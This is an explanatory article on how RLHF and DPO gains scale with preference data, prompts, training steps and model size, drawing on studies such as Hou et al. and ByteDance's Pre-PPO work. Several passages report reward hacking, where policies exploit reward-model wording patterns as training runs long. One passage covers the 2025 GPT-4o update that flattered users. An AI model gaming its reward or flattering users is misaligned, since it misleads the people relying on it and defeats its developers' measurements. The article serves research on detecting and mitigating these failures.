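# How much more preference data, prompts and compute improve RLHF and DPO, across model sizes

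## What is scaled up in RLHF and DPO, and how is the gain measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model writes fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons but skips the second model.

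RLHF can have a large effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Pretraining improves predictably as developers add text and parameters, but RLHF scales less well, according to *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024). However, both the amount of RLHF and the gain from it can be measured in several ways.

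### One prompt, from start to finish

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), paid labellers write good answers to prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in this stage for InstructGPT, and they give "five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career" as a typical request. Both RLHF and DPO start from the resulting SFT model.

Next, the SFT model writes several answers to the prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 preference comparisons, and their 33,000 prompts for this stage would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so the number of pairs overstates how much independent evidence the labellers supplied. Developers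 collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert adds in *Preference Data* that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

The comparisons then train the reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the gap between two scores:

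$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap into a probability: a gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimize the pairwise loss

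$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The loss is small when the preferred response scores clearly higher and large when the order is wrong. Since only gaps enter, adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable until someone fixes a common zero; Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations.

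In the last stage the language model, now the "policy", receives prompts with no human labels attached (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

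where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The second term is the KL penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for it: the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

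Most of this work uses one of two algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several updates on the samples, and its clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in any one round. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it does not need the extra network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward.

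### KL divergence and best-of-N

The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far training has moved the policy from its reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The value is zero if the two models are identical. If the SFT model gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy always gives the first, the value is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

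A reward model can also improve answers without any policy training. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. This amounts to a new policy, and the usual formula for its distance from the original is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 4 that is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. For N = 64 it is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats (calculated before rounding the two terms), and for N = 8,192 it is 9.01 − 1.00 = 8.01 nats. Distance grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so the number of samples needed rises quickly with distance. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the number needed for 10 nats at around 60,000 per answer.

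*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, and showed that the bound is close when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among the N. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition at moderate N, but short ones may not. With only two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any N, while the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64.

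### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that for any reward function $r$ the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward responses; $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

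$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the policy's own probabilities where the reward used to be turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

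$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the score implied by the policy's probabilities. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The average again runs over the comparisons in $\mathcal{D}$, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Each update makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In its basic form, DPO is ordinary supervised training on a fixed file of pairs. The policy generates no responses during training, which keeps compute low but also means that no one judges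 the responses it would give after the first few updates.

### Seven things a developer can add

| Quantity | In RLHF | In DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | Train the reward model | Train the policy directly |
| Prompts for the reward model | 33,000 (Ouyang and colleagues) | No separate set |
| Prompts for the policy | 31,000 (Ouyang and colleagues); about 144,000 (*DeepSeekMath*) | The prompts in the pairs |
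| Responses per prompt in policy training | 1 to 16 (Hou and colleagues); 64 (*DeepSeekMath*) | None sampled |
| Training steps | Updates on newly written responses | Updates on stored pairs |
| Reward-model size | 6 billion parameters (Ouyang and colleagues); 9 and 32 billion (Hou and colleagues) | No reward model |
| Policy size | 1.3 to 175 billion (Ouyang and colleagues); 9 to 200 billion (Hou and colleagues) | Up to 6 billion in the original paper |

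DPO thus lacks three of the seven: a reward model whose size could grow, a separate set of prompts for training it, and responses sampled during policy training. Still, many teams avoid the cost of human labelling by having an existing reward model or another language model choose the winner in each pair, and the quality of that judge then matters to DPO as well.

It is hard to change one of these quantities without changing the others. With one pass through the data and a fixed batch size, adding prompts also adds training steps. When Hou and colleagues raised the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 16, they enlarged the batch in proportion to keep the number of updates the same. This is a sensible control, but the 16-response run still had to generate 16 times as many responses. A comparison at equal compute could rank the two settings differently.

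### Four measures of gain

The easiest measure to obtain is the proxy reward, the average score from the reward model that the policy is trained against, because every run already computes it. Training maximizes this score, so a rise mostly confirms that the optimizer works. Gold reward is the score from a stronger reference judge that is not used directly to train the policy and is treated as the ground truth. Benchmark scores measure performance on a fixed set of tasks, such as the mathematics problems in MATH or the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Human preference is usually reported as a win rate, the share of prompts on which people choose the trained model's answer over a baseline's.

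Proxy reward diverges from the other three when training goes on too long. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which training reward keeps rising while scores on other evaluations peak and then fall. This stage is called overoptimization.

Benchmark scores can also fall while human ratings rise. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Yet RLHF training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the team mixed some pretraining text back in. The two measures can differ because benchmarks cover only part of what people use the model for. Classification and question answering, which suit automatic scoring, made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming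 made up about 57%. A gain on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a gain on the other.

Of the four measures, human preference is the closest to the real aim, but it is noisy and can be biased. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. People also respond to features other than quality, such as length. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the length of summaries, their models' win rate over human-written summaries fell by about five percentage points, though the larger model still won around 65% of the time. Win rates also depend on what the model is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues mostly compared their InstructGPT models with their largest SFT model, while Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, so equal win rates in the two papers do not represent the same gain.

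User approval can be a poor measure of quality, as a failure at OpenAI in April 2025 showed. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, looked good on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. Within days the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

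### A reward model in place of the labellers

Measuring human preference at many points in many training runs takes more labels than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" reward model and whose scores they treated as the true preferences. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses with a policy and labeled the response in each pair that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy, with PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

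Gold reward is very easy to measure in this setup. Gao and colleagues could therefore vary the size of the proxy or the number of comparisons while holding the rest fixed, track gold reward throughout a run, and test best-of-N up to N = 60,000. They had enough measurements to fit curves relating gold reward to KL divergence. PPO needs far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, though it works well within a single method.

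Synthetic labels are less realistic than human ones. The gold model is always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree, so the number of synthetic comparisons needed to reach a given result probably underestimates the number of human comparisons needed. Gao and colleagues name two further gaps. First, the method covers the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which is the kind of error behind the GPT-4o episode. Second, reward models tend to resemble one another. The gold and proxy models here share the GPT-3 architecture, and when both make the same mistake, the gold score counts it as a success. A policy that had begun to exploit such a shared error would still appear to improve on the gold curve.

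## Does an RLHF run keep improving with more training steps?

Extra training steps are the easiest thing to add to an RLHF run, since they need no new labels or larger model. Early work suggested that they eventually stop helping. In their 2020 summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. Moderate optimization improved the summaries, but with heavy optimization people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against the first model. The policy's scores from the two models rose together at first, but the second model's score later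 fell behind.

In a December 2024 study, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI tracked a policy's benchmark scores over a long run, which neither of these experiments did. Their study remains the main reference on how RLHF scales.

### The models, the reward and the benchmarks

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 GLM4 models with 9 billion, about 32 billion or about 200 billion parameters. Most policy experiments used the 9-billion-parameter model. The prompts came from public mathematics collections, a Chinese school mathematics set, programming contests and user conversations. About 40% of the data was general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code.

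Their reward model differs from the standard one in an important way. It learned from preference comparisons and from labels that mark a solution as correct or incorrect, with one loss for both:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_R(\phi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\Big[c\,\log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-c)\,\log\big(1-p_\phi(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the pairwise loss from the previous section. In the second, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of labeled solutions, $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that response $y$ is correct. An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect. Only the reward model's training used the labels. No program checked the policy's answers while it trained, so an incorrect solution that resembled a correct one could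 still earn a high score.

For each prompt, the policy generated M responses, with M between 1 and 16. The team normalized each reward by subtracting the mean of the M rewards and dividing by their standard deviation, so a response earned credit only if it scored above that mean. They also applied the usual KL penalty. Each gradient step used M responses to each of 128 prompts, so one pass through 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 steps.

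The team tested the trained policies on six benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench for programming, MMLU for general knowledge, and AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat quality, with its reasoning questions removed. The trained policies always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect their scores.

### 200,000 prompts at a constant learning rate

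To test the effect of a longer run, Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for policy training, over six times the 31,000 that InstructGPT used. They evaluated the policy at intervals during PPO training. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at the start and then barely changed. Hou and colleagues concluded that adding prompts does not significantly improve results with current RLHF methods, and that reward during training is a poor predictor of performance on actual tasks.

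The GLM4 experiment kept the learning rate constant, so a shrinking learning rate cannot explain why the model stopped improving. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Many teams lower it gradually towards zero, and the model then stops improving near the end because it has almost stopped changing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy appeared to level off early, but began to rise again when the researchers restarted from that checkpoint and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Under lenient grading, accuracy reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model. The gain was larger under strict grading, but much of that gain came from formatting, as the share of answers with the required tags rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. In the GLM4 experiment, the reward kept rising, which confirms that the policy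 was still changing.

The total gain from RLHF was small in these experiments, so it is harder to tell how flat the plateau is. The SFT model scored 48.2% on MATH and 21.0% on LiveCodeBench, and the best PPO and GRPO policies in the team's comparison reached 53.5% and 25.0%. If most of those four or five points arrived early, a late improvement of half a point would be hard to distinguish from noise. The evidence better supports the conclusion that further training adds little than that it adds nothing.

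The published curves also average several runs, with reward models of different sizes and different numbers of responses per prompt, so a flat curve could mean that every run is flat or that some improve while others decline. The curves cover four benchmarks and one model family. The team did not ask people to compare early and late checkpoints, so a policy could have become more pleasant to talk to without scoring higher on MATH. Finally, every run used a learned reward, so the experiment cannot separate a limit of RLHF as a method from a limit of the reward models used. The team suspects inaccurate rewards.

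### PPO and GRPO end in the same place

A weakness in PPO could in principle have caused the plateau, such as poor estimates from its value network, which GRPO does not use. Hou and colleagues trained policies with both algorithms from the same SFT model. GRPO was less stable at first, so they multiplied its negative rewards by a constant below 1, which weakened the push away from bad responses.

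| Reward model and responses per prompt | Algorithm | MATH | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 48.2 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion, 4 responses | PPO | 51.4 | 24.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion, 4 responses | GRPO | 51.5 | 21.0 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| 32 billion, 4 responses | PPO | 53.5 | 24.3 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion, 4 responses | GRPO | 52.8 | 24.3 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
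| 9 billion, 16 responses | PPO | 52.8 | 24.3 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 9 billion, 16 responses | GRPO | 52.6 | 22.8 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion, 16 responses | PPO | 53.3 | 25.0 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion, 16 responses | GRPO | 52.7 | 24.5 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

PPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.3 points in every setting on the average, which also includes GPQA and GSM8K, while RLHF raised that average by 1.3 to 3.2 points. GRPO usually kept more of the SFT model's general knowledge, as the MMLU column shows, and PPO did better on LiveCodeBench in three of the four settings.

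PPO and GRPO reached nearly the same score even though they behaved differently during training. GRPO moved the policy much further from the SFT model in KL divergence and made its responses noticeably longer, while PPO's reward rose more smoothly. This suggests that the choice of algorithm was not what limited the scores. However, the GRPO evidence consists mainly of final scores, while the detailed benchmark curves come from PPO runs. The two algorithms also share a clipping rule, starting model and reward model, any of which could limit both.

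### Runs from 2025 and 2026

In most later experiments with learned rewards, the gains also came early. In many of them, performance peaked and then declined, as ByteDance's *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports. The number of useful steps ranged from about 50 to nearly 1,000, but these counts are only roughly comparable because teams use very different numbers of responses per step.

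*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports the shortest useful runs. The team, at NVIDIA, trained Llama 3.1 policies with 8 billion parameters in two settings. In the first, a 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the policy's answers and also labeled the data used to train the smaller proxy reward model. The larger model's scores peaked after about 50 steps. In the second, the proxy learned from human preferences and other large models judged the policy's answers. Quality peaked after about 80 steps.

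The same team then tried to make the reward model harder to exploit. They trained a second policy to produce responses that the reward model scored highly and another reward model scored very low, such as text with no punctuation. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as losing answers, retrained the reward model, and repeated the procedure once. With human preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the gold-judge setting, the run's best score rose only slightly. The retrained reward model mostly delayed the decline, and the full procedure took three times the computing time of ordinary RLHF (672 GPU-hours instead of 224).

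Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, gained more from the extra steps. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks that can't be checked automatically, counseling patients and writing short stories. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. The counseling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on human preferences between stories.

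When the reward model was the only source of reward, reward rose throughout the run, but scores on two benchmarks peaked and then fell. On MindEval, where a language model rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, the policy peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On a creative-writing benchmark scored out of 100, it peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. A shortage of new prompts is unlikely to have caused the decline, because the run needed only 6,400 prompts and each task had at least 10,000. Letting the policy hold several turns of conversation with a simulated patient did not prevent the decline.

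To counter this, the researchers changed the reward during the run. Every five steps, a large language model read a sample of recent responses and described any bad habit that the reward model seemed to favor. From then on, a smaller model checked every response for the listed habits and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it found. With this change, the policy peaked at 3.92 and 62.1 and ended at 3.80 and 60.5. The remaining drop may mean little, because the last checkpoint would usually score a little below the best of many noisy ones even without any real decline. The language model that described the habits also graded the benchmarks, which could have favored the new method, but two other judges rated the same counseling conversations and found the same pattern. The early peak clearly depended on the reward here, since the same model could benefit from many more steps on the same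 prompts once the reward improved.

The benchmark matters as well as the reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran early experiments on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a reward model of the same size. Training tended to collapse, so they added stabilizing methods one at a time and recorded the best checkpoint before each collapse. One method averaged the loss within each response first, so that long responses no longer dominated an update. Another squeezed all rewards into the range from −1 to 1.

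| Method (all with a KL penalty) | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 47.47 | 52.55 |
| Loss averaged within each response | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 47.38 | 53.23 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 47.96 | 51.20 |

ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The best checkpoint in the last row came 600 steps later than the one in the first row, and its ArenaHard score was about four points higher. The programming score hardly changed, and the mathematics score was slightly lower. This is consistent with the plateau on reasoning tasks and suggests that chat quality can improve for longer. But part of the late chat gain may be superficial. With style control, which corrects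 for features such as length and formatting, the ArenaHard score fell between step 550 and step 950. The rows also differ in method, so the extra steps may not account for all of the gain.

The final Nemotron-Cascade models are the best evidence that a single RLHF run can achieve far more than the GLM4 results suggest. Wang and colleagues trained them for around 800 steps against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. For the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning, ArenaHard rose from 70.0 to 90.1 and LiveCodeBench v6 from 56.7 to 67.2, even though the prompts excluded mathematics and competitive programming. They attribute the programming gain to shorter, less repetitive answers, which leave more room for useful reasoning within the length limit. The same run lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, from 70.8 to 50.1.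 Because these scores come from before and after RLHF, they don't show when in the run the gains came. In two related experiments with the same reward model, the best checkpoints came at steps 500 and 600.

Other developers have deliberately kept this stage short. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its reasoning model for 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning but used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because more steps with them risked teaching the model to exploit the reward. The paper documents training in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. Across the whole stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat quality, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on the 2024 AIME, a math contest, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The 400 steps with preference rewards probably produced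 much of the chat gain. *Rufus-Air* (2026) placed RLHF last in its training recipe to limit the time that the policy spends on a reward it can exploit, and released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

A few runs went on for much longer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. It compared the first 1,000 steps with steps 5,000 to 6,000 on reward, KL divergence and the randomness of the policy's output. The comparison shows that training can remain stable for thousands of steps, but these measures cannot establish that the answers at step 6,000 were better than those at step 1,000.

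The clearest report of longer-lasting gains uses a different kind of reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored responses against rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain, and compared this with training on a verifier alone. On many benchmarks, the verifier-trained model improved early and then leveled off or declined, while the rubric-trained model held its level or kept improving over more of the run. However, no single final model combined all of the gains.

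## Do more training prompts help, or better-chosen ones?

The GLM4 policy stopped improving early in a run of more than 200,000 prompts, but that result doesn't show whether a larger or better pool of prompts would have helped. In March 2025, Wei Shen, Guanlin Liu and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed research group tested both possibilities in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared training on one million prompts with training on about six million, and then with training on the original million plus a selected subset of the new ones.

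### One million prompts against six million

The team trained two policies with PPO, one of about 25 billion parameters and one of about 150 billion. The original million prompts came from public sources and human annotators and covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, logic and similar tasks. The team then collected about five million more, mostly from open-source collections. (One figure caption gives six million new prompts, which is probably the total.)

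The reward depended on the task. Programs checked some answers directly, for example by running the policy's code against tests in a sandbox. For the rest, the team used a generative reward model, a language model trained to compare two answers. It scored the policy's answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was the known solution. Open-ended tasks had no known solution, so the team sampled several answers from the SFT model and used the one that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model scored highest.

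Adding five million prompts did not improve the smaller policy's overall score on the team's own test set, which was 37.7 with either pool. With the larger pool, its coding score was slightly higher (51.6 against 50.9) and its score on unfamiliar kinds of task was lower (39.0 against 40.5). Scores in the six-million run peaked near step 3,500 and then declined. Getting through six million prompts by then would require about 1,700 per step, so unless the batches were very large, the policy peaked before it had seen the whole pool. In that case, the extra prompts could affect the result only by changing the mix of prompts it saw.

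Shen and colleagues then found that the generative reward model had scored answers to about 90% of the new prompts above 0.5. This implies that the policy's answer nearly always beat the reference, which was either a correct solution or the best of several SFT answers. But when the team read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the reference. These answers contained wording patterns that the reward model scored highly, and the problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

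### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

The team's remedy, which they call Pre-PPO, is a filter on the new prompts:

1. The policy answers each new prompt, and the generative reward model scores the answer against the reference.
2. The scores are put on a common scale within each domain. Typical scores differ between domains, so a single cutoff would take most of its prompts from whichever domain scores lowest.
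3. The team keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, or roughly 500,000.
4. They add these to the original million and train the policy again.

A low score suggests that the policy can still learn from the prompt and is not yet gaming the reward on it. To save compute, the team selected prompts with the smaller policy only and reused them for the larger one.

They combined the filter with a second change, training on code and mathematics first. The table compares the result with PPO on the original million prompts.

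| Evaluation | Policy | Original prompts | Both changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | 25 billion | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| First test set | 150 billion | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| Harder test set | 25 billion | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| Harder test set | 150 billion | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |
| Human ratings | 150 billion | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 |

The harder set is the fairer test because the team chose the best checkpoint by its score on the first set, which inflates both methods' scores there. They evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 4,000. The two sets do share some prompts, however. The human result is statistically significant overall (p = 0.01), but of the five categories that people rated, only science and mathematics improved significantly on its own (+3.9, p = 0.04). The gains in knowledge and instruction-following could easily be chance (p = 0.41 and 0.39),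 and annotators noticed more problems with how code was displayed.

When Shen and colleagues raised the share of new prompts they kept from 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell noticeably. The larger selections still contained the lowest-scoring tenth, so the additional, higher-scoring prompts either did harm or crowded out better ones. The team concludes that good prompts are scarce in real collections. But they didn't test a random tenth of the new prompts, and the selected set was still 50% larger than the baseline's, so some of the gain may have come from adding a moderate number of new prompts of any kind.

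### How much came from selection

For the larger policy, most of the gain came from prompt selection. On the harder test set, Pre-PPO alone raised the overall score from 34.0 to 35.1, and training first on code and mathematics added another 0.3 points. With that early training, scores rose by about one more point each in coding and in science and mathematics, but fell by 0.8 on unfamiliar tasks.

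With the smaller policy, Pre-PPO made no visible difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the baseline leveled off, while the policy trained on selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000. This fits the idea that the selected prompts are harder to game. Training on code first helped sooner, with the coding score passing the baseline's plateau by step 1,000.

The filter seems to suit open-ended tasks better than mathematics. The team sampled five answers to each prompt and measured the edit distance between them, which is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. The creative writing and role-play prompts that the filter removed had answers that differed a lot, while the mathematics and logic prompts it removed had answers that differed only slightly. Putting the mathematics and logic prompts back improved overall results a little, so low scores were not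 an ideal way to choose prompts for those tasks. The team's explanation is that a policy that learns crude differences between answers early on becomes less able to learn fine ones later. They did not test this directly, and they describe edit distance as a rough measure.

The gains also lasted for different lengths of time depending on the reward:

| Reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
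| Verifier | Throughout the run |
| Generative reward model with a known solution | To about step 2,800 |
| Bradley-Terry model, or generative model with an SFT answer as reference | To about step 2,100, then a decline |

This ranking matches the team's view of which rewards are easiest to game. But the team used each reward on different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. For example, performance on creative writing might level off sooner than on programming under any reward.

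### Hard prompts or easy ones?

Other researchers have also found that a small part of a dataset can match the whole, but they disagree about which part. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) argued for training on hard prompts. They had each model try every problem several times, ranked the problems by how often it succeeded, and trained it with GRPO on one tenth of them. Every run used the same number of prompts, responses and updates, and a program checked the answers. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 39.4 points, compared with 34.9 for a random tenth and 8.3 for the easiest tenth.

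The advantage over randomly chosen prompts was much smaller than the advantage over easy ones. On GSM8K, the gain over random prompts ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points across three models. It was larger on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, but a tenth of that training set was only about 12 problems. In a separate test, Pikus and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model solved less than a quarter of the time. This matched or beat training on the full set in five of six comparisons.

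Their explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so the policy gains nothing from a prompt if every response gets the same reward. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ responses. They are all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a useful mixture is

$$U(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates the chance that a group of eight responses includes both correct and incorrect ones. It is 99.2% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, but only 33.7% for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. With 16 responses, the chance for these very hard or very easy problems rises to 56%. Hard problems therefore help only if the policy sometimes solves them. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) uses a problem for reinforcement learning only when the policy solves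 it between 5% and 70% of the time, and increases the number of responses if training fails.

Choosing problems of medium difficulty doesn't always help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used a small network to predict the policy's success rate on 24 candidate prompts, then trained on the eight with predictions closest to 50%. This helped two of six models, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters. For those two, picking eight of the 24 at random did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the choice of prompts clearly mattered.

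A prompt's difficulty also changes as the policy learns. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) reports that selection based on earlier results becomes steadily less accurate during training. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* team dealt with this by reselecting prompts at every step of its reasoning stage. They sampled answers to more prompts than they needed and kept the prompts whose average reward was above 0 and no higher than 0.8. Shen and colleagues chose their prompts only once, with a different model, and the larger policy still gained from them.

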